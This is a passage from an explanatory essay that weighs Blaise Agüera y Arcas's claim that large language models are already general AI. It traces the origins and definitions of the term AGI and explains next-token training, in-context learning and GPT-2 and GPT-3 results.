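# Is general AI already here? The case that large language models qualify, and what "general" was first meant to exclude

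## The claim and the technical terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is artificial intelligence whose competence extends beyond one task or a fixed set of tasks. People disagree about what more the term requires, and most speak of AGI as still to come. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google who leads its Paradigms of Intelligence research team, thinks it arrived years ago. "We already have AGI," he told Vishal Mathur of the Hindustan Times in October 2025 (*Google's Blaise Aguera y Arcas*). He argues from the "G", which stands for general. Older systems each did one task, such as recognising faces or handwriting. Once engineers began unsupervised training of large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, "we got rid of the narrow." He granted that the models lack durable long-term memory, make surprising errors and have a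 design unlike a brain's, but denied that any of this makes them less general.

Mathur compared the remark with forecasts of the time, which ranged from Elon Musk's "next year" to about ten more years from Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI. Those forecasts estimate when a model will become good enough to count as AGI. Agüera y Arcas holds that a change in the training method already made models general, and that they have improved steadily since LaMDA, an unreliable Google chatbot from 2021. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that OpenAI said AGI had possibly arrived, or become imminent, with its Astra model of September 2026. In Agüera y Arcas's view, AGI had arrived several years before that announcement.

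He has not always put the claim so firmly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said that LLMs had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. In *AI Is Evolving* (2025), Agüera y Arcas and Manyika wrote that AGI "may already be here". The summary of *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) says that it "may arrive" through societies of AI agents, which seems inconsistent with its having already arrived. Co-authors may account for some of the hedging, and the most recent essay may be referring to a stronger, collective sort of AGI. The firm version is more worth testing because the hedged ones are hard to disagree with.

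### Narrow systems

Narrow AI systems can do only one kind of task. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, only played chess. MYCIN, which Ted Shortliffe developed at Stanford in the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments for them, but could not help a patient with a broken leg. The face recogniser that unlocks a phone compares the face at the camera with the owner's and cannot tell a dog from a chair.

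Narrow systems work in different ways. MYCIN applied rules that people had written down, Deep Blue searched through huge numbers of possible moves, and a modern face recogniser is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting many internal numbers on examples. So learning from examples does not by itself make a system general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also count a system that learns several tasks at once as narrow, because its engineers chose the tasks in advance. The Santa Fe Institute's online course *Artificial Intelligence* emphasises that nobody expects a narrow system, such as GPS navigation, to solve a task that is similar to its own but different.

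### How engineers make a language model, and what happens in use

Face recognisers are usually built by supervised training, which means training on examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Someone might label a few thousand family photographs "Anna" or "Tom". The network outputs a name for each photograph, and the training program compares that name with the label and adjusts the network to make the labelled name more likely. The labels fix the task, so a network trained only on "Anna" and "Tom" cannot output "sunset". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point out that much of the hard engineering in narrow AI went into collecting and labelling data for one task at a time.

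Unsupervised training doesn't use labels. An LLM learns to predict the next word in a text, such as a newspaper article, and the text already contains the right answer, which is why specialists often prefer the term "self-supervised". Phone keyboards make the same kind of prediction when they suggest "you" after "thank". Agüera y Arcas's team worked on this feature for Google's Gboard keyboard in 2015. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab in early 2026, he said that he had not expected this kind of prediction to lead to general intelligence, and that he knew of nobody who was claiming in 2015 that it would.

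Strictly speaking, an LLM predicts tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one: "breakfast" might be a single token, while "breakfasting" might split into "breakfast" and "ing". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty from the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next:

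penalty = −log P(next token | tokens so far)

Suppose the text runs "she put the kettle on". If the model gave "on" a probability of 0.5, the penalty (with natural logarithms) is about 0.7; if it gave "on" only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The program adjusts the network to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over a vast amount of text. Nobody specifies translation or tax law as a task, which is why Agüera y Arcas and Manyika describe unsupervised training as machine learning "without stipulating a task". A sceptic can reply that predicting the next token is a task, and a narrow-sounding one. Much of the argument depends on whether it is the same kind of task as, say, translation.

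Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of it affects another. They are like the sliders on a sound engineer's mixing desk, but there are billions of them instead of a few dozen. After release, the weights normally stay fixed across all users and conversations.

Prediction on broad data is only the first stage of training, called pretraining. A model fresh from pretraining may well continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Spain?", because lists of quiz questions look like that. In post-training, developers use sample answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions to get a model that replies "Paris". Agüera y Arcas and Manyika acknowledge this later stage, but say that it improves particular skills and behaviour while most of the training stays generic. "Unsupervised" therefore describes most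 of a current model's training, but the remark to the Hindustan Times omits post-training.

The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time, including the question, the conversation so far, and any document the user has pasted in. If a user pastes in a recipe, for example, the model can double the quantities. In a new conversation, the model no longer has the recipe unless the software saved a copy and feeds it back in, because the recipe did not change the model's weights. Within the window, a model can still learn something new. Agüera y Arcas told Mathur that a model given a new word and its meaning learns the word, although its weights have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning.

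### General, human-level, superhuman, conscious

Agüera y Arcas finds the continuing debate over when AGI will arrive confusing, and he partly attributes it to a shift in what people mean by the term. He told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or something like "does it have a soul or is it conscious?"

Generality is the range of tasks that a system can do or learn, as distinct from how well it does them. Musser illustrates the difference with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else, and the first LLMs, which were barely articulate but general. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* similarly separates generality from capability. It adds that any system with limited resources has limited capability, so generality has to mean doing well on all kinds of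 tasks up to some level of difficulty. A program that gave a hopeless answer to every question would cover every topic, but nobody would call it general. The claim that LLMs are general AI therefore requires some minimum competence, and people who agree on everything else can still disagree about what that minimum is.

"Human-level intelligence" describes how well a system performs, but the term is vague. It might mean the level of an average adult or of a good specialist, on most tasks or on all of them. Many definitions of AGI include it anyway. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, which goes on to criticise the scheme, describes the usual ranking, in which narrow AI counts as subhuman however well it does its one job, AGI is roughly human-level across a wide range of domains, and superintelligence exceeds people in practically all of them. Under that ranking, a system must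 be about as good as a person to count as general. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point." But he does not side with Agüera y Arcas, and says that OpenAI's Astra still lacks a creative spark.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use the idea of superintelligence to argue that general AI need not be perfect. The LLMs of 2023 invented scholarly citations and court cases and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. But in their view, fixing every flaw, including those that people share, would mean building a superintelligence, "which is a whole other project." This is a fair reply to a demand for perfection, but it doesn't answer a critic who asks for one particular ability that nearly every human has.

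A system is conscious if it feels anything at all. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig want to keep consciousness out of the definition of AGI, because settling whether a system is conscious would not change its measured competence at any task. Asking the model does not settle the question. In *What is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) recalls asking LaMDA whether it was a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves like a person but has no inner life. The reply was that it had consciousness and feelings as much as any human. The developers of ChatGPT and Bard, Google's 2023 chatbot, trained them to give the opposite answer. In an excerpt that Mathur (2025) published in *Neural Dispatch*, Agüera y Arcas says that LLMs answer convincingly when someone asks how a character in a story feels, but that whether they have such feelings themselves is "a lot less answerable".

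The claim is about generality, and the minimum competence it requires is well below "as good as people at everything". It also assumes that doing these tasks amounts to intelligence, not just a good imitation of it. Agüera y Arcas makes this assumption openly in a Google podcast, Metacast's *The Next Leap for Intelligence* (2026), where he compares today's AI to a laboratory-grown diamond, which is a real diamond made in a different way, and contrasts it with cubic zirconia, which is a fake. In his book, he credits the underlying idea to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who concluded in 1950 that nobody could justifiably distinguish appearing intelligent under questioning from being intelligent. Anyone who rejects that step will also reject the claim, however many tasks the models can do.

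### What Agüera y Arcas concedes

The Hindustan Times gives his concessions in a single sentence, but he has said much more elsewhere, mostly about memory. He told the Poggio Lab that some researchers had hoped ever-longer context windows would eventually turn into long-term memory. He no longer thinks so. The best windows hold roughly the whole of *The Lord of the Rings*, far more than anyone can keep in mind at once, but he still regards them as short-term memory. When a user tells a model to drop one plan and take up another, the abandoned plan stays in the window, and performance suffers as such material builds up. The first response to a long, complex prompt is sometimes far better than the result of a long series of exchanges. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika describe the same gap, noting that what a model learns in a session is not stored in its weights and lasts only as long as it stays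 in the window. They expect future models to keep learning cumulatively.

In his book, he grants that the models of the time fell short of the median person on some tests and failed at some logic and planning problems that most people would find easy. He calls this unevenness "jagged". He and Manyika also note that a brain has no separate memory store and runs some 86 billion neurons in parallel, while AI models still run as sequential instructions on chips that are not brain-like. LLMs also have no bodies, life stories or long-term attachments. They think these differences bear on the ethical and legal status of AI but not on what it can do, and they argue that a plane's wing is a wing because of what it does.

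Some of these concessions weaken the case for generality more than others. Errors and jaggedness concern how well the models perform, so a model can have both and still be general as long as it stays above the minimum level of performance. The lack of memory is harder to set aside. If generality includes the range of things a system can *learn*, then a system that keeps nothing from one session to the next lacks part of that range.

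### The arguments and the objections

The claim rests on two arguments. The first is that a model trained to predict text in general, rather than to do a job its engineers chose, is no longer limited to a fixed list of tasks and can attempt any task someone can describe to it. The second is that people around the year 2000, when the contrast between narrow and general AI was new, would have immediately called today's models AGI. Agüera y Arcas supports both arguments by comparing the models with humans, saying that although their abilities are uneven, they already do a lot of things better than he or his interviewer can.

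The main objection is that general intelligence requires a system to keep learning from its own experience, which it cannot do without reliable long-term memory. The other objection is that LLMs are built and trained so differently from brains that their success at tasks is not evidence of the same kind of intelligence.

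## How the term "artificial general intelligence" was coined

People coined the term "artificial general intelligence" at least twice. Mark Gubrud, of the physics department at the University of Maryland, used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and war. Around 2002 a group of AI researchers, apparently unaware of that paper, chose it as the title of a book. So Agüera y Arcas has the date about right when he asks what people around 2000 would have called AGI. It is less clear how much the people who coined the term support his case. They used it to set their work apart from narrow AI, but in their written definitions they required much more than a system that isn't narrow.

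### The 1997 paper and the 2002 book title

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Gubrud warned of a new kind of arms race. He imagined microscopic machines, called assemblers, that could build weapons and copy themselves, perhaps as often as every fifteen minutes. A country that started one copying cycle late would have about half as many weapons as its rival, so each side would have a strong reason to start first. He presented AI as a second route to the same danger because it could automate both factories and armies. Gubrud already used the term "artificial general intelligence" in the abstract for his poster at the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, which few AI researchers would have followed.

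Ben Goertzel described the second coinage in a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?* He and Cassio Pennachin, a software developer, were editing a collection of papers on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm about it but liked the other suggestions less. In the AI Podcast interview *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he gave another reason for dropping "Real AI". He was also building specialised systems at the time, such as programs that analysed genetic data, which he considered a different kind of real AI.

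Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who contributed a chapter to the book, told Intel's podcast InTechnology that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the name together. In his own podcast account, Goertzel recalled that either Legg or Voss suggested it, and that both may believe they invented the term. The group had also discussed "broad AI" and "wide AI", and the computer scientist Pei Wang wanted "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order. The discussion took place on a private email list, so the only available evidence is the published recollections. Goertzel named Legg alone in the earlier of his two accounts, which is a modest reason to prefer that version.

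The recollections also differ on when the book came out. Goertzel and Voss both give 2005. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that shares the book's title, gives 2006, and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007. Springer released the hardcover on 30 November 2006 but printed 2007 as the copyright year, so the usual citation is Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), *Artificial General Intelligence*. The 2005 date is wrong, but it may reflect when the book was finished. The editors say in their preface that the book took three years. If they began in 2001 or 2002, as Wang and Goertzel recall, they wrote the preface in about 2004 or 2005 and then waited for the publisher. The definition in that preface is therefore probably a few years newer than the name.

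Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only after the book was out. He writes that they first met when Gubrud came to the "Second AGI Conference in 2010", but the *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* dates that conference to 6–9 March 2009, in Arlington, Virginia. The year 2009 is more likely, because Goertzel tells the anecdote to illustrate how little people in the Washington area know of each other's work, and Arlington is just outside Washington. Goertzel's recollection is the only evidence that Gubrud attended the conference.

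### Strong, weak and narrow AI

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil already used the term "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel had in mind, but Goertzel had two objections to it.

The term "strong AI" already meant something else in philosophy. John Searle introduced it in 1980 for the thesis that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind and understand things, as people do. He contrasted it with "weak AI", the thesis that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. To argue against strong AI, he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using a rulebook to choose which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that come in. The man's replies might be perfect, but he would not understand them, and Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. Goertzel summarises strong AI a little loosely, as the hypothesis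 that we should credit a system with a mind if it behaves as though it has one.

Searle's question is separate from the question of how many things a system can do. A machine that had experiences but could only play chess, for example, would be a narrow system with a mind. Goertzel and his colleagues avoided the term "strong AI", which kept consciousness out of the name but not entirely out of their definitions.

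Goertzel also objected that calling general systems "strong" implies that existing ones are "weak", which he thought was needlessly rude to the people who had built them. He pointed out that Deep Blue is a rather strong chess player. Kurzweil avoided the insult by contrasting "strong" with "narrow", but those words are not opposites. "General" is at least nearly the opposite of "narrow", and neither word is insulting.

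"General" also had a history in psychology. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. To explain this, he proposed that each score depends partly on an ability specific to the test and partly on a general ability common to all the tests, which he called g. Goertzel describes the g factor as what IQ tests are supposed to measure, and he considered the association a strong point of the new name. On the podcast he recalled that part of Legg's and Voss's reasoning was that psychologists already spoke of general intelligence, so a machine version would be artificial general intelligence.

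The analogy is limited because researchers find g by comparing people, nearly all of whom can attempt every test. But a pocket calculator's perfect score in arithmetic doesn't predict its other abilities. The g factor therefore can't be used to decide how wide a machine's range must be for it to count as general. Goertzel and Pennachin knew that g was contested even for humans. They note that many psychologists doubt whether any IQ test measures intelligence in a general way, and that Howard Gardner divided human intelligence into separate kinds, such as musical, spatial and interpersonal.

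They also considered "human-level intelligence", which some academic workshops were using at the time, but Goertzel and Pennachin rejected it in the preface. People are much better at some tasks than others, and a machine that works nothing like a person might have a completely different pattern of strengths, so they saw no sensible way to say when such a machine had reached the human level.

### Earlier attempts at generality

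Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter, describes AGI as the original focus of AI research, which most researchers had given up because it proved so difficult. One of its examples is the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed with J. C. Shaw in the late 1950s. The program broke a goal into smaller goals, and broke those down again, until each was simple enough to achieve directly. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move the bottom disc, the program first had to move the disc above it, which meant first moving the disc above that, and so on.

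The same method also worked on puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. So the General Problem Solver, unlike Deep Blue, could handle more than one task. Pennachin and Goertzel still deny that it solved "really general problems", since it did not learn and its rigid procedure suited only certain kinds of problem. They evidently thought a system could have a general-purpose method and still fall well short of general intelligence.

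John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, gave his 1971 Turing Award lecture on the lack of generality in AI programs. He later complained in print that adding one small idea to a program often meant rewriting it from the start, and that nobody knew how to build a store of common-sense knowledge that any program could use. In the mid-1980s, Doug Lenat began the Cyc project to build such a store by having trained staff type in everyday facts as logical formulas. Pennachin and Goertzel thought Cyc might one day be useful to an AGI, but had drifted from the goal and captured only a small part of the knowledge that a mind needs.

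By 2000 the results of this work were disappointing. Goertzel and Pennachin open their preface by quoting Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, who said that year that AI had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

### Gubrud's definition

Gubrud defines "advanced artificial general intelligence" in a section on AI near the end of the 1997 paper. Although "advanced" might suggest that he would have accepted a less advanced kind, he never describes one, and he drops the word in the sentence before the definition without seeming to change the subject.

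Gubrud's definition requires systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", which is mostly a requirement on the hardware. He noted that signals in computers already travelled a million times faster than signals in neurons, and he expected computers to match brains for the same cost within a few decades. A very powerful computer that only forecast the weather might meet this requirement, so this requirement can't be what makes a system general.

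The systems must also be able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge". MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, would not meet this requirement, because it reasoned only about infections and did not acquire its knowledge on its own.

The hardest condition to meet is that the systems be usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Gubrud's examples include organising and running a mine, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. "Essentially" allows for a few exceptions, but a system that could advise the manager of a mine without being able to do the manager's job would not qualify.

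This condition follows from his argument about war. Gubrud thought that people, rather than raw materials or technology, limited how fast a country could build weapons and how far it would go in using them. Workers get tired, make mistakes and go home, and soldiers may refuse to fight in a senseless war. A machine also doesn't need twenty years of education, because its owner can copy it. Those limits disappear only if machines can replace people almost everywhere, so he wrote that ability into the definition. Someone with a different purpose would have had no reason to require the same ability.

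He set no requirements unrelated to this purpose. The systems could be modelled on the brain but need not be, and they did not have to be conscious or have any other ability that their work did not call for. He expected real AI to resemble people only roughly and to develop in unexpected forms. The earliest known definition therefore does not support critics who deny that a system is AGI because it works differently from a brain or has no inner life.

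### Goertzel and Pennachin's definition

The preface to the 2007 book contains the other founding definition. Goertzel and Pennachin first admit that "general intelligence" is not fully well defined and does not mean exactly the same thing to all researchers, then introduce the definition with the words "loosely speaking".

Pennachin and Goertzel write that an AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". They don't say how much is reasonable, but their opening chapter gives some idea. It discusses Soar, a program with which Newell had tried to model human thinking as a whole. They conclude that Soar was not built to have real autonomy or self-understanding, and call it a "disembodied problem-solving tool". So an AGI has to do more than solve the problems people give it. In the same chapter they go further and describe a program that controls itself "with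 its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". If they meant "worries" and "feelings" literally, they came close to requiring consciousness, which Gubrud had explicitly not required.

An AGI can also solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts". This part of the definition corresponds most directly to the word "general", and it is surprisingly modest. An AGI doesn't have to solve every kind of problem, and the preface sets no human standard for its solutions. Goertzel and Pennachin require less here than Gubrud, who wanted a replacement for people in nearly every job.

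Finally, AGI systems can learn to solve new problems "that they didn't know about at the time of ...". A chess program may meet a position nobody has seen before, but its designers knew it would be playing chess. Goertzel and Pennachin want a system that can learn to solve a kind of problem it wasn't designed to handle. They don't specify in the preface how long the new skill has to last.

In the opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel are more exacting about learning. They list five abilities that an AGI should have if it is roughly to match the nature of human general intelligence:

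- solving problems without restriction to one domain, in the sense that a human can
- most probably, solving problems in some particular domains with special efficiency
- using its general and its specialised abilities together
- learning from its environment, from teachers and from other intelligent systems
- getting better at new types of problem as it gains experience with them

They concede that the list may lean too heavily on the human case. But they write without reservation that only a system that can learn can achieve intelligence, and that it should build on its earlier experiences and skills to learn more complex actions. This passage supports the objection about long-term memory better than any other in the founding documents, because a system cannot build on experience it has lost.

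### "Not narrow" is a weaker test than either definition

The founders were contrasting AGI with systems that did one kind of job. In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin give programs for playing chess, diagnosing diseases and driving cars as examples of narrow AI. Voss told InTechnology that in narrow AI, engineers work out how to solve a particular problem and then automate their solution. In his view, the intelligence in Deep Blue's chess belonged to the engineers, and the machine could not even play checkers. Wang reports that many researchers in the field consider AGI to be the original AI, with the "G" added to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that had come to be called AI.

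A system could fit neither of these descriptions and still not meet either founding definition. Suppose engineers build a program for no particular task, and it can make a decent attempt at any written problem, from a tax return to a sonnet. But it acts only when asked, has little idea of what it does and doesn't know, and can't run a factory. This program isn't narrow, but it lacks the self-understanding and self-control that Goertzel and Pennachin wanted, and it can't replace people on anything like the scale Gubrud had in mind. Whether it counts as AGI depends on whether the term is defined by its contrast with narrow AI or by the founding definitions. How closely today's models resemble it is a question of evidence.

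There is a decent case for defining the term by what it was meant to exclude. The contributors to the 2007 book had not agreed on a definition, and the editors asked only that each make clear which concept of intelligence he was using. The details of the preface did not become fixed either. When Wang and Goertzel introduced another volume on AGI in 2012, they wrote that the field treats intelligence as serving many purposes, not tied to a small set of problems or subjects, and as including the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas. They left the precise definition open and did not mention self-understanding or self-control in that description. One could reasonably conclude that the term meant breadth, and that the other requirements were individual researchers' theories about what a broad intelligence would be like.

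However, the definitions also repeatedly require some ability to learn, as well as breadth. Gubrud's systems acquire knowledge, and Goertzel and Pennachin's learn to solve new problems. Voss says that the most important thing is a machine that can learn a very broad range of abilities by itself, enough to become a scientist, a doctor or a call-centre operator. He refuses to call LLMs AGI mainly because their core models cannot learn in real time. Even the loose description of 2012 includes generalising to new areas, which is at least closely related to learning. The people who used the term in its early years seem to have agreed that a general system must be able to go beyond what its makers gave it. They were much less explicit about whether it must retain what it learns, and the clearest statement that it must is in the opening chapter of the 2007 book.

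The preface defines AGI as a kind of research as well as a kind of system. Goertzel and Pennachin distinguish AGI work from narrow AI and from purely theoretical research that never reaches a design for working software. A project counted as AGI work if its aim was to engineer general intelligence, even if it had not succeeded. The editors admit that none of the approaches in the book had been very successful, and that several had so far proved useful only in specialised areas. The early literature therefore contains many "AGI projects" but no AGIs. An LLM could be a general system even though it came out of research on predicting text.

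### No intelligence is totally general

Goertzel never thought "general" was quite the right word. In his 2011 post, he calls it problematic because "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general". Every actual system is better at some kinds of problem than at others, although one system can be more general than another. On the podcast, he said that complete generality is possible in theory. AIXI, a mathematical model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, would be a truly general intelligence, but it would need infinite computing power, which known physics doesn't allow.

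Pennachin and Goertzel write that human intelligence, too, "is not all that general", since much of it serves tasks our ancestors faced as they evolved, such as seeing, moving and dealing with one another. Most people are bad at estimating probabilities in the abstract, for example, but do much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation. We can handle many other kinds of problem only slowly, using mathematics or computer programs.

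A critic cannot show that a system isn't AGI just by finding something it can't do. Wang says that no AGI researcher has ever proposed a system that can solve all problems, and he quotes a 2007 paper in which he and Goertzel asked only that a system have the potential to solve any problem "given proper experience". He lists three more serious readings of the "G": solving every problem that humans can solve, solving every problem that a computer could in principle solve, or being able to *try* any problem that someone can represent to the system. Wang associates the enthusiasm for LLMs with the first reading. But Agüera y Arcas's argument that a model can attempt any task someone can describe to it is closer to the third. Wang uses that reading for NARS, his own reasoning system, and critics have called that reading vague.

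## The argument that unsupervised training made AI general

Agüera y Arcas's remark that unsupervised training "got rid of the narrow" is short for an argument with several steps. Written out in full, it runs:

1. A system is narrow if its designers fix in advance the task or tasks it can do.
2. Recognisers built by supervised training, such as those for faces and handwriting, are narrow in this sense.
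3. Models trained without labels on broad data are not narrow in this sense.
4. An AI system that is not narrow is general.
5. So models trained without labels on broad data, including today's LLMs, are general AI.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. The claim about recognisers is hard to dispute. It is less clear that a model avoids a fixed list of tasks because it was trained without labels, or that having no such list makes a system general.

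### From ten labels to any text

Students of machine learning commonly train a network to read handwritten digits as an exercise. Each picture is 28 pixels wide and 28 high, so the network receives 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. It returns ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Nobody can ask this network whether the handwriting is neat, because it has no input for a question and no output for any answer except the ten digits. If someone gives it a picture of a cat, it will still divide its probability among the digits.

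An LLM has neither restriction. Its input can include a question as well as the material that the question is about, and it produces its output one token at a time, so the answer can be any text at all. The training program adds up the penalties for all the tokens in a text and adjusts the weights to make the total smaller:

total penalty = −Σ log P(token n | tokens 1 to n − 1)

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The penalties are about 0.7 and 2.3, which add up to 3.0. The probability of the whole text is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and −log 0.05 is also about 3.0. Making the total penalty small is therefore the same as making real texts probable.

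Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, explained why this might teach a model many tasks at once. The digit reader estimates P(output | input). A general system has to estimate P(output | input, task), because the right output for an input depends on what the user wants. Some earlier systems had separate components for separate tasks, but in a language model the task can be part of the text. For example, a translation exercise can be written as the words "translate to french", then an English sentence, then the same sentence in French. The model translates by continuing the text after the English sentence.

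The penalty for the French words is part of the total penalty, so a model that predicted every token as well as possible would also translate as well as possible. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that this was a slightly toy version of the problem, and in their early experiments models learned tasks this way much more slowly than by supervised training. Ordinary web pages contain accidental demonstrations of tasks, though without neat instructions. One page in the training data quoted a man who hated the word "perfume" and thought the French "parfum" somewhat better. A model that has learned some French can predict "parfum" more easily.

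Predicting the next token is one task fixed by the designers, as sceptics say, but it contains many others, provided that the training text demonstrates them and the model learns them. Reading digits only ever involves digits, whereas predicting text involves whatever the text is about. Agüera y Arcas gave the example of multiplication in an interview with Crockett (2025), *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?* A model can memorise the products of one-digit numbers, but in his view it can't memorise all the products of three-digit numbers, so it has to work out some method of multiplying to predict those. Researchers have to test whether a model has learned any of these other tasks.

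### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do

Radford and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI with a model called GPT-2. They did not want to assume which tasks it would do, so they collected about 8 million web pages on many subjects, choosing pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and approved of. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights. After pretraining, the team gave it standard tests with no further training.

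GPT-2 was fairly good at answering questions about a passage. It scored 55 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with human answers, which matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples of the task. People score about 89. To get a summary, the researchers added "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") after a news article. The results looked like summaries but scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Without the "TL;DR:" the score fell by 6.4 points, so adding it did prompt the model to summarize. GPT-2 could also translate a little from French, even though the team had tried to remove all non-English pages from its training data. Radford and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 was still far from usable in practice.

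OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) compared three ways of giving it a task without changing its weights. In the zero-shot condition it got only an instruction, in the one-shot condition it also got one worked example, and in the few-shot condition it got as many examples as would fit in the context window, usually 10 to 100.

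The team invented some tasks that were unlikely to appear in the training data. In one of them, the model had to recover a word after a program had inserted a random symbol or space between its letters. A short few-shot prompt for this task could look like this:

```
h!o/u s.e = house
g.a r!d/e.n = garden
w/i!n d.o/w =
```

The model turns the prompt into tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. In both complete lines, the text after the equals sign has the same letters as the text before it, without the symbols. If the model has picked up that pattern, "window" becomes a much more probable continuation than, say, "door" or another string of symbols, even though nobody has trained the model to remove symbols. The software chooses a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

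When words had random punctuation or spaces inserted between their letters, GPT-3 recovered 8% of them with an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learned the task from the prompt, although they couldn't be certain that nothing similar was in the training data. GPT-3 could almost never read a word spelled backwards, however many examples it got.

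GPT-3's record on more familiar tasks was just as uneven. It correctly answered 71% of a set of trivia questions, more than models that had trained on such questions and also could not look anything up. It got 80% of three-digit additions right. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of these problems and found only 17, and some of the model's wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1. Both findings suggest that it was calculating the answers rather than recalling them. But it got only about a tenth of five-digit additions right, and it did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another.

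The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan nevertheless dates the arrival of AGI to this paper. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, Sloan (2026) says that GPT-3 beat specialised models on a wide range of language tasks. That overstates the result. Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 was sometimes competitive with the best specialised models and occasionally better. The paper is better evidence of range than of skill, because the same weights attempted dozens of tasks with only the prompt changed.

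### How a model learns from a prompt

Researchers can partly explain in-context learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the weights as holding general procedures from pretraining, and the network's temporary internal activity as holding what it has extracted from the current prompt. In the example above, the weights would hold some general ability to continue patterns, and the temporary activity would hold the rule about dropping symbols.

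*Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes two main accounts of what the network computes. In the first, it performs a kind of Bayesian inference, working out which of many possible tasks probably produced the examples, much as someone who sees "cat, chat; dog, chien" concludes that the task is translating into French. In the second, the network imitates training as it reads, because its internal calculations have the same effect as small adjustments to the weights. Some experimental evidence supports the second account. Researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs, on regression problems, in which the prompt contains pairs of numbers and the network has to predict a missing one. The network's calculations came close to gradient descent, the method that training programs use to adjust weights. It is less clear how far this result applies to a large model reading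 ordinary prose.

In-context learning depends heavily on the training data. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) reports that the ability appears when the data contains many rare items that come in bursts. An unusual surname, for example, may occur twenty times in one news story and then not again for a thousand pages. This is plausibly because a model can't learn much about such a name in advance, so it does better if it uses the earlier parts of the story. In the same experiments, transformers learned in context but recurrent networks, an older design, did not. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also stresses the diversity and scale of the data, and lists similar behaviour in forecasting and control systems that don't involve language.

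None of these findings suggests that training without labels is enough to produce in-context learning. In the regression experiments, networks learned in context even though they were trained on problems with known answers.

Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompts or only recognised tasks from pretraining, and thought both probably happened. GPT-3 must have learned to translate in pretraining, but it could use an invented verb, "to screeg", after seeing a definition. Agüera y Arcas described a more impressive case to the Hindustan Times. His team gave a model the New Testament in a language with very little written material, and it began to converse in it reasonably well.

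If prompts only selected from tasks that a model already knew, its training text would limit its range. The model still wouldn't be narrow by the argument's definition, because its designers wouldn't have set that limit by drawing up a list of tasks. But it would be less likely to meet Goertzel and Pennachin's requirement that an AGI learn to solve new kinds of problems.

### Five kinds of generality, and the comparison with ENIAC

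Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a fuller version of the argument in their 2023 essay for *Noema* magazine. They said that the leading LLMs were already general in five ways:

- Topics: the models can discuss any subject that people have written about online.
- Tasks: they can summarise, translate, transcribe speech, tell stories, deal with customers and so on.
- Modalities: some handle pictures and sound as well as text, and in principle a model could handle any signal that engineers can turn into tokens, including those from a robot's sensors.
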